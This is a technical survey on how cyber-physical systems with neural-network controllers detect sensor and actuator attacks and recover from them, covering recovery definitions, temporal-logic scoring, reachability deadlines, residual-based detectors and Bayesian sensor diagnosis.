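# Recovering learned controllers in cyber-physical systems after attacks and failures

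## Learned controllers, attacks and the meaning of recovery

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software that reads sensors and commands actuators, such as a drone, driverless car, power grid, robot arm or hospital syringe pump. A false sensor reading or a hijacked command can cause a crash, an overheated power line or a lethal dose. Recovery means returning the system's physical state to an acceptable condition, during operation, after an attack or a fault. Research on recovery is young, and the survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, ACM Computing Surveys, 2024) found few publications on it compared with the many on detecting attacks. Recovery is harder when the controller is a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

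### The control loop

Every cyber-physical system runs a loop, often many times a second. The state, x, is the list of physical quantities that matter, such as a car's position and speed. Sensors turn the state into a reading, y. The controller takes the reading and computes a command, u. Actuators (motors, valves, brakes) carry out the command and so change the state, and the loop starts again. In the simplest mathematical description, time moves in steps and both relations are linear:

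x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, B how a command alters it, and C which parts of the state the sensors measure. For a car on a straight road, the state is position and speed, and the command is an acceleration. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the next position is roughly the old position plus 0.1 times the speed, and the next speed is the old speed plus 0.1 times the acceleration. A and B hold these coefficients. If the car's only sensor is a satellite positioning receiver, C selects only the position, and the controller has to work out the speed from successive positions. In real systems, random noise affects both equations, and many systems are not linear. Around half of the methods that Lu and colleagues reviewed assume linear dynamics.

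An attack can enter at any point of the loop. Fake GPS signals can pull a yacht off course, and loudspeakers can disturb a drone's gyroscopes until it crashes. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), which deals only with sensors, adds a third example, electromagnetic interference with magnetometers.

The Stuxnet worm could reprogram the industrial controllers in Iranian nuclear facilities to change the frequency of the converters. An attacker can also block the channel to the actuators or send false commands over it.

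In these equations, an attack's entry point determines how it affects the physical state. A sensor attack changes y but at first leaves x alone. The physical harm starts a step later, when the controller computes u from the false y and the dynamics carry the error into x. In an actuator attack, the sensor readings may be accurate, but the machine receives a different command from the one the controller sent.

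### Controllers that come from training

A conventional controller can be as short as u = Ky, where K is a matrix of a few numbers chosen by an engineer. A neural-network controller replaces Ky with a much larger function, made of layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps between them. Training sets the weights, which often number in the thousands. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists "neural feedback loops" as one of several names for systems with such controllers, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a network that drives a car while keeping a safe distance. One way to train such a network is to have it imitate another controller. For *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), researchers trained networks for a cart, a simplified car and a simplified aircraft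 to copy a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead at each time step.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error instead. The function under training is the policy, which maps the current state or reading to an action (in control terms, the command). After each action a reward function, which the designer writes, returns a number: high, say, when a drone is close to its planned path and low when it tumbles. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

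G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example with γ = 0.99 from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, but only 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting alone favours the quicker route. A γ that is too small makes the policy short-sighted. Many algorithms, called actor-critic methods, train a second function alongside the policy to estimate the expected return from each state. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards.

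Both kinds of training shape how the network behaves in the situations it was trained on. In other situations, there may be no reason to expect a sensible command. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use, and *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) includes changes in dynamics, tasks and rewards as well as changes in what the robot observes. Attacks and faults can cause such shifts abruptly, as when a broken rotor changes the dynamics or a spoofed receiver changes the observations.

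In a closed loop, errors also compound. An unfamiliar reading leads to a poor command, which pushes the system into a state still further from the training data, so the next reading is even less familiar. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) identifies this compounding as one cause of failure, and according to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors from which the policy cannot recover. The experiments in *DiSA-IQL* (2025) trained policies for a soft robot on targets in the left part of its workspace, then tested them with targets on the right as well. The weakest of four training methods succeeded in 33.2% of 500 tests, though unfamiliar targets do not fully explain this result because that method was sometimes unstable on familiar targets too.

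Not every unfamiliar input causes a failure, and some dangerous inputs look ordinary. If an attacker feeds the network plausible but false positions, it responds as it was trained to, but to a situation that does not exist.

### The definition of recovery

Lu and colleagues define recovery as an online procedure, one that runs while the system operates. It starts at a time t₁, when the physical state violates some condition P, and is meant to reach a state that satisfies P at a later time t₂. The definition can also require the procedure to keep P true until some time t₃.

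Their example is a car that has to park on the road shoulder. The car's state consists of its position along the road (−100 to 100 metres), its lateral position (−10 to 10 metres) and its speed (0 to 20 metres per second). The shoulder covers lateral positions from 9 to 10 metres. P requires the car to be on the shoulder with a speed of exactly zero. A car at a lateral position of 3 metres moving at 15 metres per second violates P. A car stopped at 9.5 metres satisfies it, but one rolling along the shoulder at walking pace does not.

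P concerns only the physical state, so rebooting a hacked computer is not recovery in this sense until the car stands on the shoulder. A car driving normally in traffic also violates P, because P describes the state the system should reach after an attack or failure, which may be well short of normal service.

The bare definition would count a car as recovered even if it collided with something on its way to the shoulder. Some methods therefore define both a target set of states, which the system must reach to recover, and a larger safe set, which it must not leave on the way. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) includes a condition on the route in the definition itself. For systems that jump between distinct states, it requires a recovery strategy to always lead to a robust region without passing through states open to further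 attack.

Detection is separate from recovery. It ends with an alarm, so a drone can still fall even if its detector works perfectly. The algorithm in the 2026 work on sensor false data injection falls between detection and recovery, since it maintains an estimate of which sensors are under attack and disables the suspect ones. Robustness is built in beforehand and needs no alarm. If training has made a network insensitive to small changes in its input, a small attack never drives the state out of its acceptable range, and there is nothing to recover from. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) uses the wider term cyber-resilience for the ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to the effects of cyber-threats. Repair changes the learned controller itself, normally offline, so that a failure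 does not recur. A system can recover without repair, as when a car reaches the shoulder but its network would still make the same mistake the next day.

### Stating and scoring the condition

Engineers need a precise language for conditions such as P, and they often use signal temporal logic. It describes signals, meaning quantities that change over time. A formula combines comparisons, such as "speed is at most 20", using *and*, *or*, *not* and the time operators *always* (during an interval), *eventually* (within an interval) and *until*.

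A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and a robustness score measures by how much. Fainekos and Pappas developed such a measure for the related metric temporal logic, and *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is the usual reference for real-valued signals. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives a small example in which a signal must always stay at or below 1.1. One run peaks at 1.052, which is 0.048 below the limit, so its score is +0.048. Another peaks at 1.298, which is 0.198 above the limit, so its score is −0.198.

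The score of a single comparison is the margin by which it holds or fails. *Always* takes the smallest margin in the interval, *eventually* takes the largest, *and* takes the smaller of two scores, and *not* flips the sign. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a score of zero as inconclusive.

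Under these rules, even a perfectly parked car scores at most zero, because requiring a speed of exactly zero leaves no margin. A usable score needs a tolerance, such as "below 0.1 metres per second". The score also takes the minimum of values in metres and values in metres per second, so changing the units can change which part of the condition determines the score.

The logic can also express recovery within a time limit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it, for any condition φ, as

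¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The formula means that φ is false until some moment no later than α, and then stays true for a duration β. If φ is "y lies between 2 and 4", a signal that leaves the band has to return within α and stay there for β. Only the first return counts, so a signal that returns and immediately leaves again fails, even if it later comes back and stays.

Chen and colleagues score such a run with a pair of numbers: how far ahead of the limit α the system recovers, and how far beyond the required time β it stays recovered. If α is 10 steps and β is 20, a system that recovers after 7 steps and stays recovered for 26 scores (3, 6). They keep the two numbers separate because combining them would hide a trade-off. A run that scores (2, 5) stays recovered longer than one that scores (3, 3) but takes longer to recover, and which is better depends on the machine. *An STREL-based Formulation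 of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to space, replacing the durations with distances.

A score of this kind can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained recovery controllers this way in *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. They had to add to the reward because signal temporal logic cannot express "as soon as possible".

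### Shallow, deep and exploratory

Lu and colleagues call recovery deep if the system uses a controller that exists only for recovery, and shallow if it doesn't. In shallow recovery, the usual controller typically stays in control and a recovery module corrects its input. The terms don't indicate how sophisticated a method is, and "deep" doesn't refer to deep learning.

A method in the deep group can therefore be simpler than one in the shallow group. One method in the deep group pairs a complex, unverified main controller with a rescue controller as simple as u = Kx, a single matrix multiplication, which takes over and steadies the system while the main controller reboots. In the shallow group, one method trains a deep forecasting network to predict what an attacked sensor should be reading and passes the prediction to the ordinary controller. Another does the same with a generative adversarial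 network, a pair of networks that train against each other. Both count as shallow because they only reconstruct sensor readings, even though the machine learning is elaborate.

A few cases are borderline. In one quadcopter method, a learned policy adds corrections to the commands of a conventional controller, which always stays in the loop. Lu and colleagues classify this method as deep. Another scheme selects a response to an attack from a list of candidates. They classify it as shallow, but note that the list could also include deep responses.

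Exploratory work supplies information useful to recovery but doesn't restore anything itself. The survey has two examples. One computes the order in which to bring back devices after a mass failure, given limited resources. The other infers an attacker's goal from the behaviour of the hijacked system, so that a defender could steer the system away from it. The term "exploratory" is confusing here because exploration in reinforcement learning means trying out actions to learn their effects. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) characterises the whole method by this trial and error, but scheduling repairs after a mass failure doesn't involve it.

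The survey covers 30 papers from 2014 to 2023. Lu and colleagues drew them from selected conferences and journals, so the survey does not cover the whole field. It classifies 16 papers as shallow recovery and 2 as exploratory work. It gives the number of deep recovery papers as 11 in one sentence, 12 in the total and the tables, and 10 in a later discussion, but only 12 brings the total to 30. Lu and colleagues judge deep methods sounder than shallow ones because deep methods deliberately drive the state back to normal. They call this judgement intuitive, and the field has no agreed measure to test it.

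The survey covers cyber-physical systems in general, so only some of its methods were tested with a learned controller in the loop. Many of the papers use machine learning, but often in the detector, the state estimator or the recovery controller, while the controller under attack is conventional. Those results may not carry over to a neural network controller. Replacing a false reading with an estimate requires no knowledge of the controller's internals, which is a reason to expect the method to transfer, but the estimate will contain errors. A small error in y causes a proportionally small error in u if the controller is linear, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network unless someone has verified it. Switching to a simple fallback controller avoids that problem by taking the network out of the loop, although the fallback has to start from whatever state the network left the system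 in.

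## Setting the target, the trusted parts and the deadline

Before choosing a recovery method, engineers have to decide where the system should end up, which of its parts they can still rely on during an attack, and how long they have to act. The answers depend on each other. A distant target takes longer to reach, and a system with few trustworthy parts may only be capable of a simple stop.

### The target

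The most ambitious target is to resume the mission. *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the target set as a neighbourhood of the states the original controller was steering towards. In its example, an electric motor should turn at 4 radians per second. The target set is any speed from 3.5 to 4.5, and the safe set is any speed from 0 to 10. An attacker adds 5 to the speed reading, so the controller slows a motor that was running correctly. Recovery has to return the speed to the target set while keeping it within the safe set.

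A second option is to hold a stable state, such as a hover, and postpone the mission. For a linear system with a suitable linear controller, engineers can write the target as an ellipsoid, xᵀQx < 1, choosing the matrix Q so that any trajectory starting inside stays inside.

The third is to stop safely, like the car that parks on the shoulder. This works when the machine can stop and has a safe place to do so. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger.

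Zhang and colleagues also require every target state to be one the system can stay in. For each target state s, there must be a constant command c such that s = As + Bc. A stationary car meets this requirement, but a car rolling past the right spot at 20 metres per second does not, because it will be somewhere else at the next step. The requirement also saves computing time. A system that arrives early can wait in the target, so the software only has to look for plans of one length.

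The space between the target set and the safe set determines how far the system can stray before recovery becomes impossible. In one lane-keeping simulation from *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, the two sets are identical, so a car that has left the target has already left the safe set. A narrower target can also cause more false alarms. In the paper's simulated vehicle platoon, halving the width of the target band made them about 37 times as frequent at the same noise level, because the detector had to react earlier to leave enough time for a harder manoeuvre.

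An attacker may also strike again. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) therefore requires the system to stay safe over a whole attack cycle, from one intrusion to the next. In simulations for *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), once the normal controllers were running again, the system needed up to 3 seconds to return to a region with enough margin to withstand another attack. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who returns sooner. A target on the edge of the safe set may be a poor choice against a persistent attacker, even if it is acceptable for a single accidental fault.

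### What an attack leaves intact

False sensor readings already cause physical damage outside laboratories. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its instruments showed it far from its true position. The grounding caused millions of dollars of damage, and the salvage took more than five weeks, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. Analysts blame spoofing (counterfeit satellite signals), although the shipping company had not confirmed this when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. On 28 February 2026, interference around the Gulf disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to the shipping-intelligence firm Windward, cited in Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026).

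A fault can look the same to a ship's crew. In 2022 one of the three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began giving wrong positions, probably because of an antenna malfunction, and the ship came within 200 metres of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef. The spare units didn't help because nobody on board knew that one had failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes the case in *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024).

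A learned controller that receives a false position has even less information to judge it by than the people navigating these ships had, unless someone has built in a way to check the position. Where the attack enters determines what the position could be checked against.

| Attack or fault | What becomes unreliable | What usually stays trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings | Current readings from the affected sensors | Readings from before the attack, unaffected sensors, the record of commands |
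| Blocked or altered actuator commands | The match between the recorded commands and what the machine did | Sensors, the controller's calculations, unaffected actuators |
| Lost communication | Knowledge of anything sent during the gap | Messages that arrived, the devices at both ends |
| Altered controller code or weights | Every command the controller computes | Sensors, actuators, a clean copy or a separate controller |
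| Misleading inputs to a neural network | The network's output | The sensor hardware, the network's weights, sensors of another kind |

The table covers only attacks that happen one at a time. An attacker who both falsifies readings and alters commands takes away most of what the defender would use against either attack alone.

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can change every sensor reading, replay old ones or delay them. Their method therefore depends on readings from before the attack and on the commands sent since. It also needs a good estimate of when the attack began, because a single false reading among the trusted data would give recovery the wrong starting point. Xu and colleagues assume instead that attackers tend to corrupt as few sensors as they need. An attacker who consistently corrupts most of the sensors would violate this assumption.

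Actuator attacks also complicate recovery because the controller has to send its corrections through the same actuators. The strategies in *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* avoid states open to further attack. They assume that the controller can observe the attacked events and so detects the attack as soon as it takes effect.

When communication is lost, the controller can at least detect that a reading is missing, although it may not have confirmation that its last command arrived.

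When a network's weights have been altered, the program around the network can still be intact and most of the network's behaviour can look normal, so a period of good driving doesn't prove that the weights are sound. Reloading a clean copy removes the alteration, but it doesn't help against a misleading input, because the clean network makes the same mistake. Checking the camera for faults won't help either, because the camera may be recording the scene accurately while the network misreads it.

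Lu and colleagues found that research up to 2023 focused on attacks on sensors and communication channels and seldom addressed attacks on controllers and actuators. This gap is serious for learned controllers because an attacker can also target their weights.

### Trust in the recovery module

Lu and colleagues also found that every recovery paper assumes the recovery module is safe and works exactly as designed. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) still makes this assumption. Its attacker can alter any sensor but can't change the commands or modify the code to disable the detector or the recovery algorithm.

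Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a system with no trustworthy part has nothing to recover with. But the recovery module can overrule the main controller or replace its inputs, which makes it attractive to attackers. An intruder who controls it could suppress recovery altogether, or corrupt the stored readings so that the module steers from a false starting point. A mathematical guarantee of recovery would not protect against this, because it applies only to the module as designed.

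An attacker may not need access to the module. If a car pulls over whenever its detector raises an alarm, anyone who can trip the alarm can make the car pull over. The response therefore has to be safe even when the alarm is false.

One precaution is to keep the module small and isolate it from the complex software, which is more likely to have flaws. Another is to use the machine's inertia, since even the worst commands take time to push a heavy or slow system out of its stable set. Lu and colleagues describe a method for calculating this time, called the secure execution interval, during which the system can restart its software and remain stable whatever the attacker does. The designers still have to trust the restart mechanism and the calculation of the interval, but they have less to protect than a whole controller.

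### Reachability and the recovery deadline

That calculation is a form of reachability analysis, which works out every state the system could be in at each future moment. It starts from a set of states, X, because the exact present state is uncertain. For a linear system, each step is

X(t+1) = A X(t) ⊕ B U ⊕ V

where U is the set of possible commands, V is the set of possible disturbances, and ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. If the command is known, U contains a single value. If an attacker chooses the command, U contains everything the actuators can do. As long as X(t) lies entirely inside the safe set, no possible combination of starting state, command and disturbance has caused harm by time t.

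The recovery deadline is the last time t at which the system can still reach the target from every state in X(t) without leaving the safe set.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 100 metres from a stopped queue. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and must stop at least 5 metres short of the queue. At time zero an attacker inflates the car's distance reading, so the learned controller keeps the car at the same speed. The safe set contains every state with a gap of at least 5 metres, and the target set contains the safe states in which the car is stationary.

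Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The car can travel another 100 − 5 − 40 = 55 metres before it has to brake, and it covers that distance in 55 / 20 = 2.75 seconds. If the alarm comes at 1.0 second and diagnosis takes another 0.25 seconds, 1.5 seconds are left before the car has to brake.

An alarm at 3.0 seconds is too late. The car is still 40 metres from the queue and well inside the safe set, but even immediate braking would stop it just as it reached the last vehicle. Diagnosis takes another 0.25 seconds, which leaves 35 metres for braking, so the car hits the queue at about 7 metres per second.

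Xu and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a physical test with a small four-wheeled vehicle that followed a circular track at 0.3 metres per second. After an attack on a motion sensor, a conventional detector raised the alarm while the vehicle was still on the track, but the vehicle left the track during recovery and hit an obstacle. In a second run, a detector that accounted for the time needed for recovery raised the alarm earlier, and the vehicle recovered.

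Uncertainty brings the deadline forward. If the car's last trusted readings are accurate only to within 2 metres and 0.5 metres per second, its distance from the queue is between 98 and 102 metres at the start and between 77.5 and 82.5 metres a second later. The range grows from 4 to 5 metres in that second and keeps growing. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, a car 98 metres away at 20.5 metres per second, which has to brake by about 2.5 seconds. A wet road or worn brakes would shorten the time further.

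The detector from Xu and colleagues repeats this kind of check while the system runs. For each of the next few steps, it calculates the set of outcomes the available commands could achieve and shrinks the target set to allow for uncertainty. If the two sets overlap, a single sequence of commands reaches the target from every possible state. The check took between 1 and 4.3 milliseconds in simulation, well within the 40-millisecond control step.

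The researchers set their detector to keep a reserve of three steps in which recovery would still be possible. They ran 100 simulations for each of nine combinations of system and attack. With two conventional detectors, the reserve had lapsed by the time of the alarm in 37 to 95 of each 100 runs. With the new detector, it never had. A lapse removes the guarantee of recovery but doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, and a detector designed to maintain the reserve should do well on this measure. Still, the results suggest that accurate alarms can often come too late to guarantee recovery. They apply to linear models, and the method doesn't yet cover strongly nonlinear systems.

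Papers define the deadline differently. Zhang and colleagues calculate when the system could first reach an unsafe state if its command stayed as it is or dropped to zero, and require recovery to be *complete* by then. For the invented car, that moment is 95 / 20 = 4.75 seconds. Braking to a standstill takes 4 seconds, so the car would have to start braking by 0.75 seconds, and the alarm at 1.0 second would be too late. The car could still stop safely after the alarm, however, because braking delays its arrival at the queue. Zhang and colleagues call their deadline conservative and don't promise that a plan will always exist. The caution protects against errors in the model, but it can rule out a recovery that would have worked.

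The deadline also depends on how long the system can estimate its state accurately. Without fresh trustworthy readings, it has to calculate its present state from old ones, and in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) the error of that estimate grows steadily with time. The framework calculates a "maximum tolerable anomaly duration", the time from the start of the attack until the error reaches its permitted limit. A drone in open air may be in no danger of a collision for a minute, but the error in its estimated position may reach the limit after ten seconds. Recovery that relies on the estimate has to meet the earlier deadline.

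In a connected system, one slow subsystem can cause a missed deadline. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* includes a simulated attack on three subsystems at once. Two had a recovery time of 0.0116 seconds, and the third had a recovery time of 0.140 seconds. The third failed to recover, and the system's average temperature fell below its safe limit.

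These deadlines are useful only if an alarm is raised, and a careful attacker may avoid one by keeping the false readings close enough to normal. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* applies reachability analysis before any alarm, to warn operators when an attack could cause damage while remaining undetected. The paper tests this method on the Tennessee–Eastman process, a widely used model of a chemical plant.

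## Finding what is corrupted, since when, and what to restore first

Detection and diagnosis use up part of the time before the recovery deadline, so they need to be fast as well as accurate. They also determine which readings and components recovery can still use.

### Residuals and alarms

Most detectors of sensor attacks predict each reading from earlier readings and commands, then compare the prediction with the reading that arrives. The difference is the residual. Noise keeps residuals from being exactly zero, so a detector that reacted to single residuals would either raise many false alarms or overlook small attacks. A common remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds residuals up over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Catch You if Pay Attention*, use a version that keeps a score d for each sensor:

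e(t) = (predicted reading − actual reading)²

d(t) = max(0, d(t−1) + e(t) − ω)

The drift, ω, is an allowance for noise. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, η. Wang and colleagues set ω slightly larger than 99% of the errors they measured in normal operation and made η a fixed multiple of ω.

Consider a hypothetical noise-free sensor with ω = 1 and η = 10. An attack that produces a squared residual of 6 adds 5 to the score at each step and triggers the alarm at the third step. A squared residual of 1.5 adds only 0.5 per step, so the alarm comes at the 21st step, about a second into the attack at 20 readings per second. A squared residual of 0.9 is below ω, so the score never rises and the alarm is never triggered.

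Halving η triggers the two alarms earlier, at the second and eleventh steps, but a shorter run of unlucky noise can then cause a false alarm. Akowuah and Kong (2021) state in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that the delay and the false alarm rate cannot both be minimised, and they propose a detector that adapts during operation.

The best compromise between fast detection and few false alarms depends on how close the system is to danger. Suppose a detector averages residuals over a window of recent steps. With 16 steps, averaging cuts independent random noise to a quarter, so even a small bias stands out, but a new attack has to last for much of the window before the average moves noticeably. With 4 steps, the detector reacts sooner but only halves the noise. A drone high above open ground has time for the long window, and the detector can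 shorten it as the drone descends and the deadline gets closer. *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (2023) describes such a detector for cars. The shorter window causes more false alarms near the deadline, where an unnecessary recovery manoeuvre may itself be risky.

A residual shows that a reading differs from a model's prediction, but not why. An attacker, a worn sensor and a software bug can all produce the same residual. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) therefore covers attacks and ordinary failures together, whereas most of the surveys it compares cover only particular kinds of anomaly or a single field.

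### Which component, and since when

Besides an alarm, recovery requires identifying which components are corrupted and when the corruption began, because their readings between the start of the attack and the alarm are false.

In the example above, suppose the slower attack begins at step 101, so the alarm comes at step 121. Many recovery methods estimate the present state by roll-forward, starting from the last trusted reading. If the software treats every reading before the alarm as trusted, it starts from the false reading at step 120 and carries that error into every later estimate. The recovery controller may then push a healthy system out of its safe set. Starting from step 20 avoids the false data, but the software must then roll forward 101 steps instead of the 21 needed from step 100, and model errors accumulate at each step.

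Identifying the corrupted component in a plant is hard because a false value in one place soon disturbs readings elsewhere. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports an attack on a pump in a water system. The detector raised its alarm during the attack but flagged a flow sensor and two valves instead of the pump. The pump appeared only in the network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network relates one component to another, as one of five components linked to the flow sensor. A recovery system that disabled the flagged components would have lost three healthy ones and left the compromised pump in use. In another attack, the alarm came after the attack was over and pointed to the wrong components, so the paper counts the alarm as false and the attack as missed.

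*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* presents DeLorean, a framework designed to handle simultaneous attacks on several kinds of sensor. DeLorean examines the errors that an attack causes and uses causal analysis to trace them to the targeted sensors. It then uses earlier states to recover the vehicle.

Localisation also takes computing time. Some detectors represent a plant as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge for each interaction, and the computation they need grows with the number of edges. In *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng and Nekouei (2026) limit the number of neighbours for each node and capture system-wide interactions separately. They report a shorter detection delay with no loss of accuracy on a networked heating and ventilation system.

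### Dating the start of an attack

According to Lu and colleagues, the method from Wang and colleagues was the first to address when a sensor attack began. It uses attention, a neural-network operation that weights the items in a sequence by their relevance to one another. At every step, the network takes the commands and readings from the last w steps and produces a w × w table of weights, A, which relates the commands at each step to the readings at every step. Each row adds up to 1, so the average weight is 1/w.

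In normal operation the readings follow from the commands in a familiar way, and the weights stay fairly steady. False readings break the relationship, and some weights suddenly grow or shrink. Two numbers track these extremes:

a₁ = max(A) − 1/w

a₂ = 1/w − min(A)

In a made-up example with a 10-step window, the average weight is 0.1. If the largest weight is usually 0.14, a₁ is usually 0.04. If the largest weight jumps to 0.40, a₁ rises to 0.30, a change of 6.5 times its usual value.

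The software compares each number with its recent average and notes any step where the relative change reaches a threshold λ. An attack usually disturbs the weights for several steps in a row, so the software keeps only the first step of each run as a possible start of the attack. When the separate CUSUM detector raises an alarm, the software takes the latest of these candidates as the start. The method can therefore identify when an attack began even if the first residuals were too small to cause an alarm.

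A change of course also disturbs the weights. This is usually harmless because no alarm follows. But each new run of disturbances replaces the previous candidate for the attack's start, so if a drone turns after an attack has begun but before the alarm, the algorithm could date the attack to the turn and trust the false readings before it. Another weakness is that engineers have to find the threshold λ by trial and error, and different attacks may need different values.

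Wang and colleagues tested the method on a detailed drone simulator with 45 sensor channels, two simpler aircraft simulators and a small car standing on a stage with its wheels free to turn. For the drone, they collected 1.1 million time steps of normal data. Each test had 400 normal steps (20 seconds) and 200 steps under attack (10 seconds). The attacks added a constant bias, a slowly growing error or a random error to velocity readings. Some of these errors were very small. For example, the constant bias in one direction was only half the size of the sensor noise.

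They report accurate diagnoses that take less than 2.4 milliseconds per step on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The drone's control step is 50 milliseconds, so this leaves most of the time for other work. However, the comparison systems used the time of the alarm as the start of the attack, so they were easy to beat. The main measure, the average number of steps between the true and the diagnosed start, also counts early and late errors equally. For recovery, an estimate that is too late is usually worse, because it leaves false readings in the trusted data.

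### Beliefs, probes and disabled sensors

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, by Andersson and Dán, presents LASE-AD, an algorithm that focuses on identifying which sensors are under attack. For each sensor, the algorithm keeps a belief π, the probability that the sensor is under attack.

The algorithm starts from a map of which sensors contribute to which parts of the state estimate. The test system is a simulated cart that balances a pole. A wheel encoder and a camera contribute to the cart's estimated position, and the encoder and an inertial sensor contribute to its estimated speed. An alert about position could come from the encoder or the camera, but if there are alerts about both position and speed, the encoder is more likely to be the corrupted sensor.

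After each set of alerts, the algorithm updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

new π = πp₁ / (πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of seeing these alerts if the sensor is under attack, and p₀ is the probability if it isn't. Andersson and Dán tuned their detector to a false alarm rate below 5% and assumed that it misses 30% of attacks. In a simplified case with these rates, one sensor and independent alerts, an initial belief of 10% that the sensor is under attack rises to 61% after one alert and 96% after two. The full algorithm also allows for alerts that come in runs and for sensors that affect the same estimate.

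When the alerts leave roughly even odds that a suspect sensor is corrupted, LASE-AD can probe the system. It computes one state estimate with all the sensors and another without the suspect. Among the commands that keep the system in the safe set under both estimates, it then chooses the one for which their predicted readings differ most. The next reading will fit one prediction better than the other.

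Probing only helps if the same command has different effects in different states. In a linear system, a command adds the same term Bu to the next state whichever state estimate is right, so it can't show which one is right. The cart-pole system is nonlinear, and a push affects an upright pole differently from a leaning one.

A probe also briefly disturbs the system, so its result has to be useful enough to justify the disturbance. Andersson and Dán analyse this with a simplified choice between an unreliable test that disturbs the system little and a reliable one that disturbs it more. Suppose the unreliable test catches 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm 20% of the time, while the reliable test catches 95% with 5% false alarms. If the operator believes an attack is 50% likely, the risk of a wrong verdict is 25% after the unreliable test and 5% after the reliable one. At 90%, the risks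 are 10% and 5%. At 2%, both tests leave a risk of 2%, because neither result would change the verdict. If the reliable test's extra disturbance is as bad as a 10-point increase in the risk of error, the test is worth using at 50% but not at 2% or 90%.

In general, the beliefs at which a probe is immediately worthwhile form a single interval, if there are any. The best long-term policy probes throughout that interval and possibly outside it. After tuning against simulated attacks, LASE-AD probed when the belief was between 50% and 59%. After tuning on attack-free data, it never probed, which gave the researchers a passive version for comparison.

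When LASE-AD flags a sensor as suspect, it disables that sensor and recomputes the recent state estimates from a buffer of stored readings, leaving out the sensor's data. Exactly when the attack began therefore matters less than it does for methods that go back to the last trusted reading. The start time still matters if the attack began before the oldest entry in the buffer, because the recomputation would then start from an estimate that already contains the error.

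Andersson and Dán ran 50 ten-second simulations of each method in each scenario and counted a run as a failure if the pole fell past 90 degrees. In one scenario, the encoder's readings were false from 3 to 6 seconds and the inertial sensor's from 4 to 7. In another, the encoder, the inertial sensor and the camera gave false readings one after another. Some of the five comparison methods survived a half-second attack on the encoder, but all five failed in every run of the longer attacks. One of them used only predictions after the alarm, and it failed even though the researchers gave it the exact time the attack ended.

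Both versions of LASE-AD failed significantly less often. The probing version did better than the passive one, especially against attacks on several sensors. In the overlapping attack, the passive version still gave the encoder a high probability of attack during the last second, after the encoder had returned to normal. The probing version lowered that probability sooner.

The results come from one simulated system with constant false offsets and a conventional linear controller. Disabling sensors makes the state estimate noisier, and the control error grew when attacks targeted several sensors. A neural-network controller might handle that noise worse than the linear one did.

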